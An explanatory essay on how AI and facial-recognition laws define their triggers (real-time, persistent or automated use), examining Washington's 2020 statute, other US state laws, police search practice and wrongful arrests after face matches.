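# AI rules triggered by real-time, persistent or autonomous use, and whether they miss the most common uses

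## How a rule's definitions decide what it covers

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence usually reserve the strictest duties for uses that they define in advance. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, restricts police most tightly when they identify people "in real time", as those people pass a camera. European data-protection law gives people special rights against decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Several rules for developers of large AI models apply only once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Each of these conditions is a trigger, meaning that the duties apply only to uses that meet it.

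Critics of such rules argue that the trigger often misses the most common uses of the technology. A detective who searches a database with one old photograph is not scanning anyone in real time, and when an official approves a computer's recommendation, a human has been involved. Judging whether the critics are right requires facts about how people use the technology and what other laws apply to those uses, as well as the wording of the trigger.

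### A sign on a restaurant door

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a legal rule as a generalisation that serves a background justification, usually imperfectly, and illustrates this with a restaurant sign that says "No dogs allowed". The rule's trigger is that the animal is a dog, but the owner presumably wants to keep out animals that would disturb the diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers cases that its purpose does not concern, such as a well-behaved guide dog that would disturb nobody. It also lets in a bear, which makes it under-inclusive, since it leaves out a case that its purpose would cover.

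A waiter who treats the sign as a rule of thumb will follow its purpose, admitting the guide dog and turning away the bear. One who treats it as a rule in Schauer's full sense will apply its words even where they give the wrong result. Real officials fall somewhere between the two, and they find it easier to excuse the guide dog than to exclude the bear. Excusing the dog only narrows the rule, but excluding the bear means using a power that nobody clearly granted, and a legislature that named dogs may have meant to leave other animals alone. Schauer cautions that this contrast rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse. Still, it gives a reason to expect that an omission from a statute will last until the legislature repairs it, while judges and police quietly make exceptions where a statute covers too much.

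A use that a rule's definition misses is not necessarily unregulated. Weaker duties and other laws can still apply to it, and they can be strict. In the same way, a sign on a restaurant door might not cover bears, but a city ordinance on dangerous animals could still keep one out.

### Why drafters accept a bad fit

A drafter could avoid both errors by writing the purpose itself into law, but Schauer's traffic example shows the drawback. A police officer who can ticket anyone driving faster than fifty-five miles an hour has to measure a speed, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to judge each time what safe driving is. The speed limit will sometimes catch a careful driver on an empty road and miss a reckless one doing fifty in fog. But drivers know beforehand what it forbids, a court can check a ticket against a speed reading, and the legislature, not the officer, decides where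 the line falls. A trigger such as "more than 10^26 operations" in training appeals to people who write rules for AI developers for the same reasons.

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which followed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, lists requirements for legal definitions. Over-inclusive definitions conflict with the European principle of proportionality, under which a law must not go further than its aims require. Under-inclusive ones make a law ineffective. Vague ones conflict with the principle of legal certainty in Europe and the "vagueness doctrine" in the United States, under which courts can strike down a statute whose meaning ordinary people have to guess. A definition should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort using the information they normally have.

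Schuett argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does badly against the criteria for a legal definition. A definition based on achieving goals covers harmless game-playing programs but leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. Schuett would have lawmakers define the sources of risk instead: a technical approach, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as making decisions without a human. All three do well on precision and practicability, but Schuett scores each as under-inclusive. For instance, a rule that covers only automated decisions leaves out every system that makes a suggestion and lets a person decide.

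Schuett's remedy is to combine elements. For example, a rule could cover only facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with one particular training method. Each added element makes the rule more precise and excludes more of the harmless systems, but it also creates another way for a system to fall outside the rule. Schuett gives this drawback little attention.

Some triggers reflect political compromise rather than a need for certainty. In November 2019 two US senators, the Republican Mike Lee and the Democrat Chris Coons, introduced the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act. It would have required federal agents to obtain a warrant before using the technology to track a person's public movements for more than 72 hours. The surveillance itself is no different after 72 hours than before. According to Brookings' *Highlights setting guidelines for facial recognition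 and law enforcement*, the sponsors wanted a middle ground between a total ban and a "Wild West". A threshold lets each side say it gained something.

Drafters also target the use that people fear most. For facial recognition, that is live use, in which software compares faces with a watch-list as people pass a camera. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in an existing photo or recording with a database. *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition*, part of Georgetown Law's 2016 study *The Perpetual Line-Up*, put continuous searches of live video in its highest risk class because they would end people's freedom to walk down a street without identifying themselves to the police. It put searches that match a bank robber's face from a security camera against mug shots in the lowest class because they are similar to fingerprint analysis. Regulators who think this way put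 the heaviest burdens on the worst risks and lighter ones elsewhere, so they leave out ordinary uses on purpose.

### Live interception and stored records

American law distinguished between live and stored information long before rules on facial recognition did. The Wiretap Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intercept a communication in transmission without authorisation, and police may intercept one only under a procedure that a judge supervises. The Stored Communications Act, another part of the 1986 law, covers messages and records held by a phone or internet company, and its requirements for police are often less strict.

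*Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) describes how the Act's protections vary with the type and age of the data. Police need a warrant based on probable cause to get the contents of a message that a messaging provider has held for 180 days or less. For older contents, a court order or a subpoena is enough in some cases, if the police show relevance and notify the customer. An order or a subpoena may also be enough for records without contents, such as data about who contacted whom. Service providers stored little in the 1980s, so the lighter rules covered little data. Congress has barely changed the text since, but providers now keep almost everything, so those rules cover much more.

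Location data followed the same pattern. The Georgetown researchers reported that by 2016 most courts required a warrant for police to track a phone in real time, but federal judges disagreed about whether police needed probable cause to see where a phone had been.

The Supreme Court considered stored records in *Carpenter v. United States*. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of records from wireless carriers showing which cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, and these placed the phone near four of the robberies. The FBI used an order under the Stored Communications Act, which requires only reasonable grounds to think the records relevant, according to Justia's summary, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). By five votes to four, the justices held that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable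 searches, and that the police generally need a warrant for it. Their reasoning suggests that stored data can be at least as intrusive as live tracking, because a carrier's records cover everyone and let the police go back to a day when they suspected nobody, whereas live tracking works only on someone they already have in view.

The UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) reproduces the passage in which the majority limited its ruling. The majority took no view on real-time location data and did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras. The decision therefore does not settle whether police need a warrant to run a face through a database.

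It also left open how much data police can obtain before it counts as a search. The Supreme Court answered that for phones in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a credit union robbery in Virginia, Google had given police location data covering two hours at most, and a federal appeals panel thought that period too short for Fourth Amendment protection. The justices disagreed, reasoning that even brief monitoring can expose a person's politics, religion or relationships, and that the Amendment applies even before an intrusion has gone too far.

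Facial recognition entered this body of law by analogy with phones. The Georgetown researchers took one of their five risk factors, the distinction between "real-time" and "after-the-fact" use, directly from the phone cases. Six months after *Carpenter*, Microsoft called for legislation triggered by persistent use. Police would need a court order, except in an emergency, for "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces" (BetaNews, *Microsoft says it is time for government regulation of facial recognition*). The ACLU of Washington agreed with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that faces deserve the same constitutional protection as phones, but found a remedy limited to tracking "not reassuring". The Lee–Coons bill set a numerical threshold for persistence and copied its warrant procedure from those for wiretaps and phone searches, as Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers Propose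 Bill Limiting Government's Use of Facial Recognition* (2019).

Real-time and persistent triggers cover different uses. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF958* (2023), a bill with the same 72-hour threshold, defines ongoing surveillance as a sustained effort to track an identified person "whether in real time or through application of the technology to historical records". A detective who traced someone through a week of old footage would meet that definition, but a rule limited to real-time use would not cover the search. Neither rule would cover a single search with a single photo, though surveillance law could. Ferguson's law review article *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) proposed requiring a probable-cause warrant to identify a face from a database. It also proposed banning generalised face surveillance, and either banning tracking or holding it to something like the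 Wiretap Act's stricter standard.

### Four questions about any trigger

To find out whether a trigger misses the most common use, and whether that matters, one has to ask:

1. What share of actual use falls outside the trigger, and in what unit?
2. Which remaining rules apply to the use outside it?
3. Did the drafters leave that use out on purpose?
4. Does the harm lie inside the trigger or outside it?

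The share of uses that a rule misses is weak evidence of how well those uses are protected, because another rule may cover them. The Wiretap Act covers only interception in transmission, so almost all the messages that a provider holds fall outside it. Police still need a warrant for the contents of a recent email under the Stored Communications Act, but that Act's terms give an old email weaker protection.

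A rule's text sometimes shows that an omission was deliberate. The Lee–Coons bill let agents identify a person without a warrant provided that "no subsequent attempt is made to track that individual's movement", as quoted in an article by the journalist Scott Shackford. Its drafters considered one-off searches and chose not to require a warrant for them. Congress in 1986 can hardly have made the same choice about decades of stored email that did not yet exist. A deliberate omission may still be a bad one, but critics then have to argue that the policy is wrong, because pointing out the gap will not persuade the people who put it there.

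A rule triggered only by real-time use does not address harm that comes from the database being searched. The Georgetown framework's middle class, "high risk", consists of searches that may be entirely retrospective. They are dangerous because police compare one suspect's photo with the driver's licence pictures of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. In 2015 the photos open to the FBI's face-search unit included about 330 million from civil sources such as licences and visa applications, and about 32 million from arrests and other criminal or forensic sources.

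### How the unit changes the answer

The dominant use of a technology is its most common use, which depends on what is counted. A hypothetical police force carries out 100 live deployments in a year, scanning 1 million faces, and runs 10,000 searches with single photos. Each deployment produces ten alerts, and each photo search returns a list of twenty similar faces. (Ferguson reports that real systems may return as many as twenty to fifty.) The law puts its strict duties only on real-time use.

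| Unit counted (all figures invented) | Live | Single-photo searches | Share outside the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police operations | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Faces submitted for matching | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Possible matches shown to an officer | 1,000 | 200,000 | 99.5% |

Depending on what is counted, the law can accurately be said to miss 99 per cent of one police force's facial recognition in a given year or to cover 99 per cent of it. The counts also include repeats, because a commuter who passes the camera twice counts as two faces, and a detective who tries three photos of one suspect has run three searches.

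The unit used to measure a rule's coverage should depend on the harm. Faces scanned is the right unit if the concern is that cameras will frighten people away from a protest, and by that measure the real-time trigger is well targeted. For wrongful arrests, it matters more how often the software shows an officer an innocent person's face, and nearly all of those cases fall outside the trigger. The same difficulty arises with AI models, where the coverage of a threshold on training computation can depend on whether one counts models or users. British police forces use both real-time and retrospective facial recognition, so their figures allow the two to be compared using real counts.

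## Washington State's facial recognition law of 2020

Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed Senate Bill 6280 on 31 March 2020, and the law took effect in July 2021. It governs facial recognition use by state and local agencies, including the police. It uses real-time and persistent triggers to determine which searches need a judge's approval, and a detective's search with a single old photo meets none of them.

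### The three uses that need a warrant

The law, codified as *Chapter 43.386 RCW* (Revised Code of Washington), restricts the use of facial recognition for "ongoing surveillance", "real-time or near real-time identification" and "persistent tracking".

The law defines ongoing surveillance as using the software to follow where "a specified individual" goes in public over a period of time, whether in one place or several, and either live or by running the software on "historical records". The definition excludes "a single recognition or attempted recognition of an individual" if nobody then tries to track that person's movement over time.

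Persistent tracking means following a person "on a persistent basis without identification or verification of that individual". Tracking becomes persistent if the agency keeps the person's facial template (the pattern that software extracts from an image of a face) "for more than forty-eight hours after first enrolling that template", or if it links the tracking data to other information that identifies the person or would make it possible to do so. Enrolling a template means adding it to the gallery of faces that the software searches. The 48 hours run from enrolment, however long the tracking lasts, so an agency that follows a face for ten minutes and keeps the template for three days has engaged in persistent tracking.

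"Identification" means checking whether an unknown person matches someone in the gallery whose identity the agency knows. "Recognition" is broader and covers a match with anyone in the gallery, whether or not the agency knows who they are. The chapter does not define "real-time" or "near real-time".

An agency may carry out the three restricted uses if it has a warrant or if "exigent circumstances" exist, meaning an emergency that leaves no time to get one. A court order is enough if the agency's only aim is to find or identify a missing person or to identify a dead person. To issue that order, the judge need only find that the information is likely to be relevant, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

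### Five uses tested against the text

The table applies these definitions to five things an agency might do when there is no emergency and nobody is missing.

| Use | Closest category | Warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a still from a shop's camera the next day | None | No |
| Tracing one known person through a month of recorded footage | Ongoing surveillance | Yes |
| Photographing someone stopped in the street and searching at once | Near real-time identification | Probably |
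| Following an unnamed face for 47 hours, then deleting the template | Persistent tracking | Unclear |
| Comparing passers-by with a watch-list of named people | Real-time identification | Yes |

The chapter's reference to "historical records" covers the month of footage, but only if software analyses the faces. The chapter does not apply when an officer traces someone by clothing or car. In November 2026 an audit by NYU School of Law recommended that Seattle police get a warrant before using their surveillance networks to reconstruct anyone's past movements, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026).

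The law is less clear about a photo taken in the street. It excludes a single recognition only from the definition of ongoing surveillance, so the exclusion does not cover a search that is also a near real-time identification. The *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, concludes that the limit on near real-time identification "appears to disallow even a single recognition" unless the agency has a warrant, a court order or an emergency. On that reading, an officer would need a warrant to search a photo at the roadside but not to search the same photo the next morning. The chapter does not specify when a search stops being "near real-time". A court could instead decide that the phrase refers to live video, in which case the roadside search would not need a warrant either.

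If an agency tracks an unnamed face for less than 48 hours and doesn't link the track to other data, such as a car registration, the tracking is not persistent. It may still be ongoing surveillance. That definition requires a "specified" individual, and a detective who picks one face out of a crowd has arguably specified that person without knowing their name. If so, the warrant requirement applies from the start, and the 48-hour test matters only for systems that follow everybody, such as one that measures how a crowd moves through a station. If "specified" means "known by name", the detective can track the person for almost two days without a warrant.

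Suppose the watch list instead contains the face of an unknown robber, taken from a security video. A live alert for that face is a recognition, not an identification, because the agency does not know who the robber is. If the software raises one alert at one camera and does not track anyone, the use seems to fall outside all three categories.

### How the legislature chose the trigger

At first, the bill restricted only ongoing surveillance, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*. Police could carry out such surveillance with a search warrant or, under certain conditions, on an agency director's decision. According to the Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), opponents told a House committee that the bill put weak restrictions on "just one narrow surveillance use" and left police free to use the technology broadly.

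The committee's amendment, printed in the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280*, went much further. It barred agencies from using the software for "any surveillance" without a warrant, and gave creating a facial template, conducting an identification and performing a recognition as examples. All five uses in the table would have needed a warrant, including the search with the shop's still image. The amendment had no exception for emergencies or missing people. It also provided that a match alone was not "reasonable suspicion", the modest standard police must meet to stop someone briefly.

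The House passed an amended bill by 63 votes to 33, and the Senate refused the changes. The bill went to a conference committee, whose first report the Senate did not adopt. Both chambers approved a second version on 12 March 2020, the last day of the session, by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The final bill restricted three categories of use, whereas the Senate had started with one and the House committee had wanted to restrict nearly all uses.

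Washington's legislators had a text in front of them that covered the ordinary photo search, so they left it out on purpose. However, the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules* said the bill required police to obtain a warrant or court order "for use, except in emergency situations", which a resident would reasonably think covered every search.

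Microsoft had been asking for such a law since 2018 and welcomed it on the day it was signed. Its post *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* called the warrant rule "protection against mass surveillance" and described the statute as the first anywhere devoted exclusively to controls on the technology. The post also acknowledged that Senator Joe Nguyen, the bill's lead sponsor, worked for Microsoft. The ACLU of Washington and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the bill, for what Biometric Update's *Washington state restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* called "essentially opposite reasons".

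### Whether other uses are "freely allowed"

The ACLU of Washington objected that the law regulates only three uses, while "enrollment, recognition, non-real-time identification, and verification are freely allowed". Verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be. The objection accurately describes the warrant rule, but the rest of the chapter applies to any facial recognition service an agency uses, including one that only searches old photos.

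Before an agency begins, it must file a notice of intent with its "legislative authority", which for a city police department is the city council. It must then write an accountability report that covers, among other things:

- the purpose of the system and the decisions it will support;
- how long the agency will keep data, and who will have access;
- the rate of false matches, and how the agency will respond if independent tests put the error rate above one per cent;
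- the likely effects on civil rights and on particular groups.

The agency must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings before it finishes the report. It must then publish the report at least ninety days before putting the system into use. It must update the report every two years and consult again if it wants to use the system for a new purpose.

Other duties apply once the searches begin. The agency must train its operators and keep records good enough for an audit. Its supplier must provide an interface that lets outsiders test the software's accuracy across race, sex, age and other traits, though the law does not require anyone to run the tests. If tests reveal unfair differences, the supplier must produce and carry out a plan to address them within ninety days. Police may not search with a sketch, and they may not choose whom to run searches on because of race,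 religion, political views or attendance at a lawful event.

The rule most likely to affect a particular suspect is that a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Police need probable cause to arrest, so they cannot lawfully arrest someone on a match alone. They may combine a match with other evidence, but the chapter does not specify how much they need. It also omits the House committee's provision on reasonable suspicion, which leaves open whether a match alone can justify a brief stop.

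If prosecutors bring charges, the agency must tell the defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial" that it used the software. Only defendants have this right, so people whom police question and release, and others whose faces appeared on the list of possible matches, may never find out.

The chapter requires "meaningful human review" and testing in real operating conditions only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. These include decisions about criminal justice and decisions that affect civil rights. An arrest surely qualifies, but an agency could argue that an ordinary search that only gives a detective a name to look into is not yet such a decision.

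The ACLU was only partly right to argue that agencies could use the technology "without any restrictions" on entire crowds at stadiums, places of worship or street corners. Agencies would need a warrant to scan a crowd live against a gallery of named people, because that is real-time identification. If they filmed the crowd and ran the recording through a database a day later, each match could count as a single recognition and need no warrant. They would still break the law if they targeted a political rally for its politics, or used the software to record who had exercised the right to protest.

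The objection about enforcement is stronger. The ACLU wrote that if agencies ignore the law, "nothing will happen to them". The chapter sets no penalty, makes no official responsible for enforcing it, and does not bar unlawfully obtained matches from being used in court. Biometric Update reported that the bill gave individuals no right to sue. Councils receive the accountability reports but need not approve them, whereas the House committee's text would have required councils to adopt each report in a public meeting.

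The law also exempted agencies with a contract in force on 1 July 2021 from filing a notice or a report until they renewed or extended the contract. The Security Industry Association read this as exempting existing systems from the whole law, but the wording limits the exemption to the section on notices and reports. The warrant rule and the duty to inform defendants applied to existing systems from the day the law took effect. The House committee had proposed making agencies suspend those systems until they complied.

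### What Washington agencies have filed

No single register would show whether agencies comply, because each local agency files with its own council and state agencies file with the Technology Services Board. The board must post the notices and reports it receives, according to *Facial Recognition*, a page run by the state's technology agency, WaTech. In August 2023, WaTech gave notice of a plan unrelated to policing. *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (2023), by Kehoe, the state's chief information officer, describes a new login system for state services that might let residents choose to prove their identity by face or voice. WaTech had not yet decided to use facial recognition, and it promised to follow the chapter if it did.

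So the notice requirement covers even a voluntary login, which carries far less risk than a police search. Some local governments have gone beyond the chapter. King County, which includes Seattle, restricted its own offices' use of the technology in 2021. According to Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff country offices*, the effect was limited because the sheriff's office had already said it did not use facial recognition and the ordinance did not bind the cities within the county.

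### How American police use the technology

Police in the United States use facial recognition "almost always" to identify a suspect who appears in a photo, according to the national ACLU's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). In New York, an officer with a picture of an unknown suspect sends this "probe image" to the police department's Facial Identification Section, which compares it with stored photos (Legal Aid Society, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). Staff then review the possible matches. The department's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), states that the software is not integrated with its other technologies. Washington's law would not require a warrant for New York's procedure.

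Nobody appears to publish a national count of such searches, but some cities report their own. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives the number of requests the department fulfilled, the crimes involved and the leads produced. It recorded no searches that violated policy between 1 January and 28 December 2025. Biometric Update reported in *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* that the department has made fewer searches since it tightened its rules.

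Live use has been rare. Police in Tampa tried it on the streets of a busy neighbourhood in 2001, and Stanley writes that the system did not identify anyone in the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on.

The exception is New Orleans, where a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, runs Project NOLA, a private non-profit that collects video from more than 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property. About 200 of them compare passing faces with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people and produce hundreds of hits on busy days, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The lists include people wanted by the authorities and others Lagarde added because he suspected them of serious crimes. From early 2023 to April 2025 the network sent alerts to officers' phones. At least 34 arrests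 followed, and the police left them out of the quarterly reports that a city ordinance required, according to an investigation by *The Washington Post* cited in Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

Washington's warrant rule therefore doesn't cover the use of facial recognition that is most common among American police departments. The most common use could well be different if measured by the number of faces scanned, since 200 cameras in a tourist district may scan more people in a weekend than a large department searches for in a year. The drafters required a warrant for a use that hardly any American police force had adopted, which makes sense if they wanted to stop it from becoming normal.

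New Orleans also shows that a rule can fail even when its definitions are not at fault. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed limited use of facial recognition in investigations and banned it as a "surveillance tool", but police used the live alerts anyway. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, but emails obtained by a researcher show that officers were still sending photos to Project NOLA that November. The sponsor of a proposal to authorise the arrangement withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

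Some of those emails contained requests that Washington's law would treat as ongoing surveillance. One officer, with a suspect already in custody, asked for video of the man from before the robbery. Project NOLA keeps recordings for 30 days and can retrieve every appearance of a face in them, so a request like this can lead to the month-long trace in the table above.

Washington's law might not have covered the network, though, because it applies only to technology "used by a state or local government agency". An officer who sends a photo to a private operator and asks for a search is probably using the service. But Lagarde also sends police what he calls "unsolicited" tips about people he knows they want, and a department that only receives a tip can argue that it has used nothing. The chapter addresses systems that an outside body runs "on the agency's behalf", but treats them as something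 to describe in an accountability report.

The same limit leaves out private businesses. However, *The good, the bad, and the regulated*, a presentation by the state's privacy office, points to Washington's My Health My Data Act, which requires consent to collect biometric data and lets people sue. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (July 2026) therefore overstated the gap when, discussing shops, it called facial recognition "virtually unregulated" in Washington.

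### Bills with similar wording

Washington's law excludes a single recognition from ongoing surveillance, much as the Lee–Coons bill of 2019 did. But it lacks that bill's 72-hour threshold, so tracking someone for an afternoon can count as ongoing surveillance.

California's Assembly Bill 2261, reproduced in LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Technology*, used nearly the same definitions, including the 48-hour test. But like the early Senate version in Washington, it would have required a warrant only for ongoing surveillance, so checking each passer-by once against a watch-list would not have required one. California's bill had stronger enforcement provisions, with regular audits by the state auditor and power for the attorney general to seek civil penalties. It would also have overridden local rules on facial recognition, which Washington's chapter does not do.

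The Minnesota Senate's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2025* (2025) has the same title and 72-hour threshold as the Lee–Coons bill, as did the state's 2023 bill. It covers only an "identified" individual, so following an unnamed face would never count toward the threshold, however long it lasted. But it would let a defendant ask a judge to exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the rule, a remedy that Washington's chapter lacks. Like Washington's law, it requires no warrant for a search with one photo, a type of search that other states have since begun to regulate directly.

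## US state laws that cover the ordinary police face search

Some state laws apply to the search itself, so they cover a detective who runs a single old photo. According to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025), fifteen states limited police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024. Four of them (Maine, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah) required a warrant, a court order or probable cause for an ordinary search. Maryland required none of these but restricted searches to certain serious crimes.

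| State | What police need | Crimes covered | Who must learn of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana (2023) | Warrant | Listed crimes against the person | Defendant |
| Utah (2024) | Warrant and a published policy | Any | Prosecutor |
| Maine (2021) | Probable cause, but no judge | Any crime punishable by a year or more in prison, and some lesser ones | Nobody |
| Massachusetts (2021) | Court order on a lower standard | Any | Nobody |
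| Maryland (2024) | No warrant | Listed serious crimes | Defendant |

### What each law covers

Montana Code Annotated's *Use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2023) sets conditions, including a warrant, for police who "perform a search using facial recognition technology" and for those who obtain or use the results, so an officer who asks another agency to run the search also needs a warrant. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, police may search first and get the warrant within 24 hours. A court order is enough to look for a missing person or identify a dead person.

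Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) describes facial recognition technology as software that compares an unknown face with a database, regardless of when the picture was taken. It also defines "continuous facial surveillance", which includes scanning stored footage as well as live video. Senator Kenneth Bogner, who sponsored the law, told the Missoula Current that the law prohibits such surveillance and so removes "the form of the technology most likely to be abused".

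The Utah Legislature's *Public Surveillance Prohibition Amendments* (2024) requires a warrant before a government body may "obtain biometric surveillance information", which means using biometric software to identify or locate someone from "future, current, or historical information produced by the digital monitoring of an area". Because the definition includes "historical" information, the rule also covers searches of recorded footage. Police need no warrant at airports, courthouses, public schools, police buildings and government-run critical infrastructure, or when they have documented reasonable suspicion that a specific person is threatening violence. The usual court-recognised exceptions also apply.

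Maine's law, Maine Revised Statutes' *Facial surveillance* (2021), bans officials from using the technology, with exceptions. Police may request a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, or to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. They must send the request to the state's motor vehicle bureau or, for searches by the FBI or another state, through the State Police. No judge reviews the request. Courts must exclude unlawfully obtained results, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue to stop it.

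The Massachusetts law covers attempts to identify "an unidentified person" by comparing their face with images of people whose identity is known. Massachusetts Legislature's *Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions* requires police to get a court order, based on reasonable grounds to believe that the information is "relevant and material" to an investigation. ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) called this standard "an extremely low threshold". The FBI met a similar standard when it obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone records. Police need no order to identify a dead person or in an emergency involving a substantial risk of harm.

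The Massachusetts definition of a "facial recognition search" excludes searches of "moving images or video data", so it does not cover police running a known suspect's face through a month of recordings. Washington's law, by contrast, requires a warrant for that month-long trace but not for a search with one photo.

### A shop camera in Montana and Utah

Suppose a shop's camera records a man leaving with a jacket he has not paid for, and the next day a detective wants to run a face recognition search on a still of his face.

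In Montana the detective cannot run the search for a theft, even with a warrant, because theft is not on the list of serious crimes. Every state offence on the list comes from the chapter *Offenses Against the Person* (Montana Code Annotated, 2023), which covers homicide, assault, robbery, sexual crimes and similar offences. The list also leaves out some violent crimes in that chapter. It includes aggravated assault but not plain assault or partner or family member assault, which both appear in *Assault and Related Offenses* (Montana Code Annotated, 2023).

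If the man held a knife to the cashier, the crime is robbery, which is on the list. The detective then has to:

1. show probable cause that the man in the still committed the robbery, and obtain a warrant;
2. run the search, without altering the picture in ways the software's maker did not intend;
3. have a person review the result before the police make any final decision against him;
4. find other evidence, because a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause.

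Montana Code Annotated's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* (2023) requires the police to tell a defendant about the face search in good time before trial. It also makes a result inadmissible if police broke the rules to get it.

Utah's rule depends on the source of the picture, regardless of how serious the crime is. The detective needs a warrant and the department needs a published policy, because the shop's camera monitors an area, its recording is historical information, the software would identify a person from it, and the shop is not an exempt place. Courts recognise consent as one exception. The shop's owner can agree to hand over the recording, but it is an open question whether that also counts as consent to a search of the customer's face.

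The answer changes if a passer-by took the picture on a phone, because one snapshot is hard to describe as "the digital monitoring of an area". An older Utah law, *Government use of facial recognition system with image database* (Utah Code, 2025), would then apply if the detective wanted to search driver's licence photos or another government database. It doesn't require a warrant, but it does require a written request, a case number, and a "fair probability" that the person is connected to a felony, a violent crime or a threat to life. A trained employee runs the search, and a second person must agree that the match is probable.

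That older law covers only databases of pictures that the government took. If the detective searched the phone photo with Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures copied from social media and other sites, neither Utah law would clearly apply. Laperruque reads the 2024 law as covering every police use of facial recognition to identify someone, but the law's reference to monitoring an area makes that doubtful.

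### What a warrant costs the police

Laperruque argues that a warrant rule would protect people from abuse while hardly slowing legitimate investigations. Facial recognition has mainly helped police identify an unknown person in a picture that shows them committing a crime, and that picture gives police probable cause. Police who wanted to list everyone at a protest or entering a mosque would have no such picture and could not get a warrant.

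The argument works for the robber with the knife. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2023) gives it some support. Of the ten searches it lists under a court order, seven concerned theft or fraud, including cheque fraud, card skimming at a cash machine and stolen jewellery. But a Massachusetts order is easier to get than a warrant, and the report does not count the times an officer decided that applying was not worth the effort.

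It is weaker when the picture shows a witness. A detective may have good reason to find a woman who watched a stabbing, but she has done nothing wrong. The states treat her differently:

- Maine does not allow the search, unless she is missing or in danger.
- Montana allows it with a warrant if there is probable cause to believe that she witnessed a serious crime.
- In Massachusetts, her identity would easily count as relevant and material.
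- Utah's warrant rule does not specify whether police may search for someone who is not a suspect.

Laperruque objects to Montana's clause because one assault at a large protest could become a pretext for identifying dozens of people who stood nearby. Removing the clause would prevent this, but it would also stop police from finding the woman. Laperruque would instead let police search for a witness only when the investigation makes it necessary, which seems better.

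A picture may also show someone who was present but did not commit the crime. In 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cheque fraud after matching his face to a still from a bank's security video. The match was correct, but Vernau had gone to the bank that day with a genuine cheque. To get a warrant, a detective would have had to explain why the man in the still was the fraudster. That might have exposed the mistake, unless the judge simply accepted the detective's account.

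### Wrongful arrests

By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted eight people whom American police wrongly arrested after a face search, and at least two more cases have become public since. The true number is unknown, partly because police often do not disclose that they used the technology.

| Person arrested | Police investigating | Year | Picture searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | 2019 | Still from a phone video |
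| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 2019 | Photo on a fake driver's licence |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | 2020 | Still from a shop's camera |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis area | 2021 | Still from a transit camera |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland | 2022 | Still from a bus camera |
| Randal Reid | Louisiana | 2022 | Still from a shop's camera |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | 2023 | Still from a petrol station's camera |
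| Jason Vernau | Miami | 2024 | Still from a bank's camera |
| Trevis Williams | New York | 2025 | Still from a security camera |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | 2025 | Still from a bank's camera |

None of the ten involved a live search, so a rule triggered only by real-time use would not have applied to any of them. The table does not show that live searches are safer. American police have rarely used them, and New Orleans police kept arrests from live alerts out of their official reports, so mistakes there would have been hard to find.

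A warrant rule would probably not have prevented most of these arrests either. Where the picture showed the offender, police had probable cause to search for that person's identity, and a judge would have had little reason to refuse a warrant. The errors came afterwards, when the software returned someone who looked similar and police accepted the match. Limiting searches to certain offences would have done more in some cases. Montana's list of offences does not include theft or cheque fraud, so it would have ruled out the searches that led police to Robert Williams and Vernau.

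### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

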